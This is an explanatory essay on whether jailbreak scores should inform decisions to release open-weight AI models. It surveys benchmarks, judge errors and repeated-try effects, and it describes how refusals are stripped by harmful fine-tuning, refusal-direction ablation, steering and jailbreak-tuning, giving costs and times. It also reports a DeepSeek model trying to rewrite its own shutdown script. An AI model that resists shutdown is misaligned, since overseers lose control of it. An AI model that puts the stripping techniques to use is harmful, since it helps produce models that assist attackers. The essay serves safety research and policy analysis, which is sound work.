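# Do Jailbreak Scores Matter for Decisions to Release Open-Weight AI Models?

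## Open weights, refusals and release decisions

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Most developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, train them to refuse harmful requests. Before a release, many developers also test how often cleverly worded requests get harmful answers anyway, and they report the result as a jailbreak score. The score is clearly relevant to safety when a model runs only on its developer's servers, but its meaning is disputed for open-weight models, because anyone with the parameters can remove the refusals instead of using clever wording to get around them.

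### What a downloaded copy allows

A language model turns text into numbers, performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them, and turns the result back into text. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, or weights. Training sets the weights, and they encode nearly everything the model can do, including its grammar, its knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse certain requests. The weights are stored as very large files. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) published in August 2026, needs at least 217 gigabytes to run, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). That is too much for an ordinary laptop but not for a rented server.

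People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey by more than a hundred experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Even so, anyone with the weights can run the model on a private machine, without sending sensitive records to an outside company. They can also study the model's inner workings or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Developers have used fine-tuning to adapt models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical notes. Because these benefits are large, never publishing weights is not an obvious answer. However, people can also use fine-tuning to make a model harmful.

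A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI cases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it published that model's weights later that year and people were downloading them more than three million times a month. Sites that host model files can delete them, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone else kept. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone switch to it.

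### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards on the server

Some safeguards are built into a model's weights. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and a developer may also remove hazardous text from the training data so that the model never learns it. Whoever hosts the model runs the other safeguards, which are called service-level safeguards. The host may filter questions before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. Its staff can also watch for patterns of abuse, check who their customers are and close accounts.

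When a developer releases a model's weights, users necessarily receive only the safeguards built into those weights. The developer can include a filter in the download, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch it off. Safeguards in the weights may also be easy to remove, but they still apply after release. Safety training and filtering the training data both affect the weights, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, slightly overstate the case when they call safety training the only mitigation that still applies after release. They recommend such filtering themselves.

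DeepSeek, one of the largest publishers of open weights, issued a risk policy on 3 December 2026 that takes account of the difference between a model and its server-side guardrails. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company does not supply those guardrails with the weights, so it leaves them out when it tests any model it plans to open. An outside evaluation about a week earlier suggests how much they can matter. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that the safety organisation Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without provider-side guardrails and 12% with them. That test concerned the model's own conduct rather than harmful requests from users, but the same caution applies to jailbreak tests, because testing a model through its developer's website also measures the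 effect of filters that a downloader does not get.

### The options between publishing and withholding

Release is not a yes-or-no matter. Bengio and colleagues describe a spectrum of access, and for present purposes five positions on it are enough.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still take back | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Nothing | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
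| Hosted access only | Send requests to a model on the developer's servers, and sometimes fine-tune it there | Access, for one account or for all | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Access for vetted users | Use the model once the developer has approved them | Access, though not any weights already handed over | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Staged release | Gain access in steps, with the weights last | Everything up to the last step | GLM-5.3 |
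| Full release | Download, run, change and share the weights | Nothing | DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 |

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted users because the model could build complete cyberattacks without help. Trusted defenders got access first and found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic.

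Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. It presented the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security holes than the company had planned. Vetted security partners examined it in controlled settings, and access then widened. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported that the company added two weeks of safety evaluation. On 28 August, Z.ai published the weights of what was then one of the two highest-ranked open models. This order puts the irreversible step last, so a bad test result at an earlier stage can still prevent it.

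*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) puts Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that favour closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, among those that favour open ones. The division is not strict, because OpenAI also released the open-weight gpt-oss, though it delayed the release in July 2025 to test it further.

### Jailbreaks and tampering

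A jailbreak is an input that gets an unmodified model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Tampering changes the model: the attacker alters its weights, or the internal signals that pass through it while it runs. (Bengio and colleagues use the word differently, for secret interference while a system is under development.)

Suppose a bookshop runs an assistant trained to refuse when customers ask how a detective novel ends. One customer jailbreaks it by claiming to be the novel's proofreader, and it names the murderer. The jailbreak doesn't change the weights, so the assistant still refuses the next customer who asks plainly, and the shop can add a filter that catches the proofreader story. Now suppose the shop had published the weights. A reader downloads them and retrains her copy until it no longer refuses. This is called tampering, and the result is a stripped model, which names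 the murderer to anyone who asks. The shop has no control over her copy, and she can share it with her friends.

A jailbreak score measures how well an unmodified model resists users who try to get harmful answers through prompts. Testers usually report it as an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers under a given attack. It doesn't measure how long it takes to remove the model's refusals by retraining it. Open and closed models can both be jailbroken, as Casper and colleagues note, but publishing a model's weights adds the threat of tampering. Closed models can be tampered with too, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have used it to remove refusals. However, those companies can inspect what their customers are doing and stop them.

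### When a test matters to a choice

A test is decision-relevant if at least one result it could return would change the choice being made. The idea has an exact form in decision theory under the name "value of information". Let $a$ stand for an option, $r$ for a test result and $U(a)$ for how well things turn out under option $a$. Without the test, the best anyone can expect is $\max_a E[U(a)]$. With it, they can choose after seeing $r$, so the expected gain from testing is

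$$E_r\big[\max_a E[U(a)\mid r]\big]-\max_a E[U(a)].$$

This gain is never negative. It is zero when the same option is best for every possible value of $r$, even if $r$ is measured perfectly.

Suppose a laboratory has timed how long a skilled locksmith needs to pick a door's lock, but the manufacturer has printed the key's pattern in its catalogue, and any key-cutter will copy it cheaply. A woman is deciding whether to keep jewellery behind the door, and the thief she worries about reads catalogues. She will keep the jewellery at the bank whether the laboratory reports ten seconds or ten hours, because the thief will have a key.

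Her neighbour wants to keep children out of his garden shed. Children will rattle the handle and try a hairpin, but they won't order a key. He can therefore use the same laboratory report to choose a lock, rejecting one that opens in ten seconds and accepting one that holds for ten hours.

Before release, a developer must decide whether to publish a model's weights. Somewhat counterintuitively, a poor jailbreak score can weaken the case for withholding them. If simple prompts already get past the model's refusals, keeping the weights private provides little protection, and publishing them adds little risk. Whether jailbreak scores matter therefore depends on the specific decision and on whom the refusals are meant to stop.

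### The dispute over the score

The case against using jailbreak scores in release decisions starts with the fact that a person with modest skill can remove an open-weight model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites one early experiment that did this with less than $200 of computing. Only one person needs to do it, because others can then download and share the modified copy. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report thousands of these copies on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from gpt-oss. A version that refuses nothing can therefore become available whether the original model resists nearly every jailbreak or none.

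On this view, a developer should measure what the model can do for someone who has already removed its refusals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes this position on worst-case assessment, which it says must cover malicious fine-tuning. A good jailbreak score cannot justify release if that assessment finds serious danger. If the model poses little danger even without its refusals, a poor score adds little danger either. The score therefore doesn't change the release decision, as in the jewellery case.

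Refusal training can still hinder many people who might misuse an open model. Bengio and colleagues accept that safeguards are easier to remove from open models, but add that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to do so, while highly motivated attackers remain a concern. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers by their resources, and their "ordinary users" leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. The largest open models take serious computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. Other people never handle the weights because they use the model through a hosting provider, a company that runs it and sells access. Refusal training still applies to anyone who uses the model unmodified, and the jailbreak score measures how well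 it holds. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes testing before release as a first filter against the most foreseeable harms, but concedes that fine-tuning removes a model's guardrails with very little computing power.

Another part of the reply is that "no great danger" does not imply "no difference". Worst-case tests check for catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon. A model can pass them and still be useful for fraud or harassment, where a few more refusals might prevent some harm.

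At least one developer, Anthropic, has treated a poor score on an open model as a serious matter. Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 after its weights were released and used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, in simulated attacks that did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. They concluded that the lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so this conclusion should be read with some care. A larger problem is that it assumes better refusals would have stopped some attackers who would not have obtained a copy with the refusals removed. If all of them would have obtained one, the harm comes from GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits, and an attack success rate of zero would not have reduced it.

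Tse and colleagues see this problem too. They observe that users with few resources don't have to remove a model's refusals themselves, because a professional team can do it and re-release the result for them to download and run. How useful a jailbreak score is to a release decision then depends on how many would-be misusers would use the developer's original version rather than a modified one, and how much harm they could do with it.

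## What a jailbreak score measures

A jailbreak score is usually a single percentage, but careful testers can get very different percentages from the same model. Their choice of harmful requests, attacks, grading method or number of tries can change the score a great deal.

### Requests, attacks and a judge

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out a standard procedure so that testers could compare their results. HarmBench starts from 510 harmful behaviours, such as writing a program that secretly records keystrokes. An attack method turns each behaviour into one or more prompts, the model answers them, and a judge (usually another AI model) decides whether each answer counts as a success. If $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the prompts for a behaviour $y$, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, then the attack success rate is

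$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f(x_i),y\big).$$

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked on all the models. An attack success rate therefore describes one model under one attack, and a low rate may only mean that the testers picked an attack the model happens to resist.

A jailbreak score also depends on which requests are tested. One HarmBench researcher searched Google for answers to 20 random requests from each of several test sets. The searches answered about half of the requests from two older sets, but none of the sampled HarmBench requests that came with specific background material. A model that answers requests Google could also answer gets a worse score, even though those answers add little danger.

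Some requests in these sets aren't harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that answers the other nine is still scored as less safe.

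### Counting refusals and grading for usefulness

The simplest judge is a program that searches each answer for phrases like "I can't help with that" and counts the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that this makes jailbreaks look far more effective than they are. They tried to reproduce a published attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The model stopped refusing, but its answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

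Their own benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests with answers that a grader can check. A judge model decides whether each answer is a refusal, then marks how specific and how convincing it is, from 1 to 5. After rescaling both marks to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

Suppose a model tells a would-be burglar about locks, and the judge rates the answer 3 for specificity and 4 for convincingness. These ratings are converted to 0.5 and 0.75, and the answer's score is their average, 0.625. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that complies but gets the lowest rating on both scales.

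Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers to jailbroken requests, then compared those ratings with the scores from automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. The phrase search also tended to rank less effective jailbreaks above more effective ones, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

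HarmBench instead counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tries to do what was asked, even if the resulting code doesn't run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to separate a model's willingness from its ability. That seems right for checking whether refusal training worked, but the usefulness of the answer matters more for estimating harm. In practice the two standards may give similar results, because the HarmBench judge's scores agreed with the human raters' almost as well as StrongREJECT's did.

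Counting refusals can give a very different result from grading the answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models. An attack that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time according to a judge that followed StrongREJECT's rules. When they read one model's answers, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

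Nobody had checked the judge behind the 2.7% against human ratings, so that may not be the true figure. A judge that grades usefulness is also not always the strictest. For another of the attacks, the StrongREJECT-style judge gave a score of 37%, while a third judge, a classifier trained on human preferences, gave 0%.

Judges also make mistakes at different rates on different models. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected score is then

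$$E[\text{ASR}]=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it makes different kinds of mistakes, so one model scores 46% and the other 60%. Judge errors distort the score more when a model is very robust. If an attack works 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of successes but wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes, the reported rate is nearly 6%, and most of that is false alarms.

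### How hard the attacker tries

A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so it may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

With $p=0.02$ and $K=100$, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A developer could accurately report a 2% attack success rate for a model that someone willing to make 100 attempts would usually jailbreak.

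This calculation assumes that every request has the same 2% chance of being answered. Suppose instead that the model always answers two requests in a hundred and never answers the other ninety-eight. The average is still 2%, but repeating a request never changes the result. Testers have to repeat the requests to find out which case a real model is closer to.

Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B, an old and small model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording, with no jailbreak. None succeeded on a single try. When they sent each request 100 times, the StrongREJECT-style judge found at least one successful answer for 50% of the requests, and one researcher's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. The phrase search gave 100%, partly because it counted gibberish as success.

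Published comparisons don't always give each attack the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which a new attack beat an older one by 89% to 31%. The new attack had 392 tries at each request, and the older one had one. Even an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

Repeated tries matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A company that hosts a model can notice a customer who sends the same refused request a hundred times, and close the account. Nobody monitors a person who runs a downloaded copy, and each extra try takes little computing. A success rate for single tries is therefore a poor measure of what such a person could get from the model.

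Effort can also mean time spent looking for a better prompt. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, for the safety research organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers then tried three attacks that needed no machine learning expertise, and each got answers to nearly all the requests.

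In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) ran StrongREJECT on the same model and got a score of 0.032, where 0 is the safest possible score.

| Test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attacker's effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (Struppek and colleagues) | None | 0% answered |
| StrongREJECT (Agarwal) | One turn per prompt, from a fixed set | Average score of 0.032 |
| Jailbreak already public for an earlier DeepSeek model (Struppek and colleagues) | About 15 minutes | 100% answered |
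| Second jailbreak (Struppek and colleagues) | About 45 minutes | 99.6% answered |
| Third jailbreak (Struppek and colleagues) | About 150 minutes | 99.6% answered |

Both results probably describe the same model accurately, even though they look contradictory. Agarwal used a fixed set of prompts and did not adapt them to the model, so his result is close to the one for direct requests. Judged by that score alone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would seem very robust, yet 15 minutes was enough to get past its refusals. The quickest attack was also the most successful, and it had already worked on the previous version. DeepSeek could have found that weakness before release by trying a jailbreak that was already public.

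### When only the stated purpose changes

Models sometimes comply with harmful requests without a jailbreak. Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a British non-profit, launched a benchmark at the United Nations in July to measure how AI models respond to requests for help with terrorism. The pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each prompt got one answer, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal.

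In some of the testers' requests, the user openly wanted to cause harm. In others, the technical content was the same, but the user claimed to be a researcher. This change alone raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Many models' refusals seem to depend heavily on what users say about themselves, which a misuser can easily lie about. A test that uses only openly malicious requests will make such models look safer than they are.

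The models fully refused in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. A program that looks for refusal phrases could easily count these responses as refusals, so it can understate harm as well as overstate it.

The results also depended on the topic. Models refused roughly 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security, planning and autonomous operations. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism identified, and a different selection might have produced a noticeably different average.

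Two of the 27 were stripped models, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. This suggests that the other models refused because of their safety training, not because they were unable to answer. Compliance doesn't show that every answer was dangerous, so Tech Against Terrorism compared answers with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went further than the searches.

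A larger run in October covered more than 130 systems, and 60% failed, according to Kitson (2026) in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* also reported that three in five models failed. But Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*, which drew on the CBS report, applied the figure to models whose refusals had already been removed. That would make it a measure of what remains after tampering rather than of how well refusal training works.

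### Filters that belong to the host

Testers often use an open-weight model through a company's service because they don't have the hardware to run it themselves. Any filters the company applies then affect the score.

Agarwal, who runs a small independent auditing outfit, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He tested it through Moonshot's own service and through a separate hosting provider that ran the published weights without a filter.

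| How Agarwal reached Kimi K3 | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's service, with its filter | 98% | 70% |
| Published weights at another host, with no such filter | 86.5% | 4% |

Through Moonshot's service, Kimi K3 appeared very cautious and almost useless, but most of the harmless requests got empty replies, which Agarwal attributes to the filter. Anyone who credited the 98% to the weights would think the model answers 2% of unsafe requests, when the published weights answered 13.5%. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because the model also reasoned before answering in one set-up and not in the other.

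Filters can also distort tests of knowledge. Agarwal gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons, and it got 26.4% right. A filter blocked 757 of the questions, and the model got 65.1% of the rest right.

Struppek and colleagues ran the FAR.AI test on DeepSeek's own service, so some of the refusals of direct requests may have come from a filter, and the weights alone might not refuse all of them. The attacks' 98–100% success rates are stronger evidence about the weights, because a filter can block a harmful answer but is unlikely to create one. A downloaded copy should therefore be at least as easy to jailbreak. DeepSeek's new policy of testing planned open releases without server-side guardrails avoids mistaking a filter's refusals for the model's.

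### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A jailbreak might get a model to answer but make the answer worse. Souly and colleagues saw signs of this when they applied jailbreaks to harmless exam questions, which a model should have little reason to refuse. The jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's marks.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure the loss without having to judge whether, say, instructions for a bomb would work. They trained or instructed models to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, jailbroke them, and checked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that disappears:

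$$\text{tax}=\frac{\text{accuracy before}-\text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{accuracy before}}.$$

The jailbreak tax is the percentage of its normal accuracy that a model loses when it is jailbroken. It is calculated only on the questions that the jailbroken model answered, so refusals don't affect it. A model that normally gets 90% of questions right but gets 45% right when jailbroken has a jailbreak tax of 50%.

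The tax varied widely between attacks. One reduced accuracy on school mathematics by up to 92%, while others barely reduced accuracy. How often an attack got an answer was not clearly related to how good the answer was, so a high attack success rate can mislead. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of questions right. An attack that always gets an answer, but with a tax of 92%, yields correct answers to about 7% of questions. An attack that gets an answer only 30% of the time, but with no tax, yields correct answers to 27%.

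A poor jailbreak score would be less worrying if most jailbreaks made models much less useful. Struppek and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept nearly all of its usefulness in biology, chemistry and coding after it was jailbroken, which is evidence that most jailbreaks don't do this.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with Anthropic's Claude models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tried 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, and the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Under the most effective attack, Opus 4.6 lost only 2%.

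Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability when they compared three sizes of Llama 3.1. One reason may be that most of the jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues used hide the request in some kind of code, which stronger models are better at decoding. Another possible reason is that all three Llama models came from one older generation, so they may not have covered a wide enough range of ability to show the trend. Zhu and colleagues work at Anthropic and tested only its models, but the result from DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests that the pattern isn't limited to Claude.

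Averages also matter less than they seem to, because an attacker who gets poor answers with one jailbreak can switch to another. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable, which seems right for questions with short answers.

Jailbreaks may still considerably reduce a model's performance on longer work. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on an agentic task, the average reduction was 40%. People who have the weights can avoid much of this loss by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing, which Nikolić and colleagues found left accuracy largely intact.

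## How refusals are removed from open weights and what it costs

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals with little loss of ability, because refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, then teach it to decline certain requests. This later training changes how the model responds to a question about explosives but leaves its knowledge of chemistry in the weights. Similarly, the bookshop's assistant still has the murderer's name in its weights after it learns not to reveal it. Undoing that refusal takes far less work than teaching the assistant the novel.

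### Why refusal wears away so easily

Refusals can weaken even when nobody is trying to remove them. To study what changes inside a model when this happens, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless material, producing 138 altered versions (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*). They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful test requests a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

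Cao and colleagues tested whether the training had blurred the difference between harmful and harmless requests inside the model, or whether the model still distinguished them internally but refused less anyway. They built probes, simple statistical classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to predict whether a request is harmful. They fitted the probes to each original model, then applied them unchanged to the altered versions.

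At the end of the user's request, the probes could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones in all 138 versions. Given one of each, they ranked the harmful one higher more than 99.8% of the time, even in a version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the probes missed 39% of harmful requests in a typical version with weakened refusal, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The more a version's compliance had risen, the more the signal just before the answer had weakened, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

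The altered models therefore still represented harmful requests as harmful, but refused them less often. A probe can detect information in a model without showing whether the model uses it, so this result doesn't fully explain how refusal works. It is consistent with the view that refusal is a shallow behavior that can weaken while most of the model stays the same.

### Refusals lost by accident

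Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After fine-tuning on 1,600 general examples of instructions and answers, none of which encouraged harmful responses, it began to lay out a plan. It still refused after the same amount of training on school maths problems.

Across the eight models, training on general instructions often weakened refusals, while training on maths problems and medical exam questions mostly did not. The one exception was OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points after training on maths problems. Cao and colleagues trained each model on each set of material three times, changing only the random numbers used in training, and the three results differed by as much as 26 points.

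Adapting an open model can weaken its safeguards even when nobody intends it to. A shop that adapts one to answer its customers has no obvious reason to suspect this, and the developer's jailbreak score describes only the original model. The shop would have to test its own version, because even another version made from the same material could behave quite differently.

Attackers can also exploit this weakness. *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026) describes a way to remove refusals with harmless examples. A company that sells fine-tuning might not catch such an attempt by searching the training data for harmful text.

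### Three ways to strip a model

The most direct way to remove refusals is to train the model further on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough to raise the attack success rate above 70% for two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Another method suppresses the part of a model's internal activity that carries refusal. While a model processes a request, its internal state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a single direction in this space that controlled refusal in each of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased this direction, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they strengthened it, the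 model refused harmless requests too. For example, one model declined to describe the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues could make the change permanent with a small edit to the weights, without further training or examples of harmful answers. Later researchers have disagreed about whether refusal depends on one direction or several, but the edit can be effective without capturing everything about refusal.

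Users can also leave the weights alone and steer the model by altering its internal signals as it processes each request. Arditi and colleagues showed that suppressing the refusal direction in this way is mathematically equivalent to their edit to the weights. However, steering needs extra software every time the model runs, whereas an edited model is an ordinary file that anyone can run.

### What removal has cost

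Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) ran the early experiment with a budget of under $200, reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 70B, which had been the most capable open-weight model when Meta released it, by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. The budget covered renting one graphics processor (GPU) and creating the training examples.

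The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the altered model refused five (0.6%). Lermen and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can overstate an attack's success, but a person also read all the altered model's responses and added any refusals the search missed. The model's score on a general-knowledge test went from 0.62 to 0.63, so the change did not visibly reduce its ability.

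Other researchers soon spent much less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites an experiment that compromised a model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten examples and less than $0.20. It also cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, that a few dozen examples can remove safeguards in minutes. The institute itself describes removing safeguards from open-weight models as quick and cheap.

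Removing refusals also takes less skill than it used to. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of stripped models on public websites, people needed a working knowledge of a model's internals until November 2025, when free software automated the process. The Financial Times tried such software in May 2026 and removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. The newspaper gave examples instead of a refusal rate, so its test does not show how complete the removal was.

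The software's creator told the Financial Times that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If so, a developer that expected those refusals to hold for the first few months, while others prepared for the new model, would have been badly mistaken.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of open-weight models and found no uniform trend toward newer models being harder to strip of refusals, even though developers know about these methods. After edits that suppressed refusal directions, the share of refusals that survived ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher in the newer model than in the older one. After a different kind of edit, the difference ranged from 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Young gave each method a limited number of attempts, so a more persistent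 attacker might remove more refusals.

### Training a model to fall for a jailbreak

Attackers can also combine jailbreaks with fine-tuning. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) added jailbreak prompts to the harmful examples used for fine-tuning. This trains the model to comply with a particular jailbreak, which the attacker then includes in each request. They mainly targeted closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that customers could pay to fine-tune, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, both now old. They also tested two small open-weight models.

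The most effective jailbreaks set a model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse. Fine-tuned models scored 0.8 or more with these jailbreaks on StrongREJECT's scale, where 1 is most harmful. When Murphy and colleagues used several strong jailbreaks only as prompts, without fine-tuning, no model reached 0.6. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on harmful examples without a jailbreak produced a score of only about 0.35.

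Fine-tuning a closed model cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Fine-tuning an open-weight model took about 15 minutes on a data-centre GPU. Three of the four OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues checked kept roughly the same general-knowledge scores after jailbreak-tuning. The fourth, GPT-4.1 mini, lost some accuracy after every kind of fine-tuning.

Murphy and colleagues advise companies and policymakers to assume that releasing a fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", which is just as capable but can be used for any purpose.

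The study also found that jailbreaks that worked better as plain prompts tended to work better in jailbreak-tuning. A developer could therefore use prompt tests, which take less compute than fine-tuning, to look for weaknesses that fine-tuning would make worse. However, this finding comes from comparing different jailbreaks on the same model, so it doesn't show that a model with a better jailbreak score is harder to strip of its refusals. Few of the jailbreaks worked well as plain prompts, either.

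### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

Studies of tampering often use different models, attacks and scores, which makes their results hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters each. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against attack.

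Six of the nine attacks fine-tuned a model on harmful material, and three of those six were forms of jailbreak-tuning. Two others fine-tuned it on harmless text to imitate accidental loss of refusals. The last altered the model's internal signals at run time. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 variations of each fine-tuning attack on each model.

They then chose the variation that produced the most harmful answers without costing the model more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. If $H(m)$ is the StrongREJECT score of a tampered copy $m$, $A(m)$ is its accuracy on the general test and $A_0$ is the original model's accuracy, they looked for

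$$\max_m H(m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A(m)\ge 0.9\,A_0.$$

The limit matters because tampering that removes a model's refusals can also leave it too inaccurate to be useful. Without the limit, the most harmful copy of Qwen3-8B under one attack got only 18% of the general questions right, compared with 59% before the attack.

Even with the limit, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all reached scores between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, averaging 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.81 or 0.82, so an attacker would lose little by using the simpler method. The run-time attack was comparatively mild against the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

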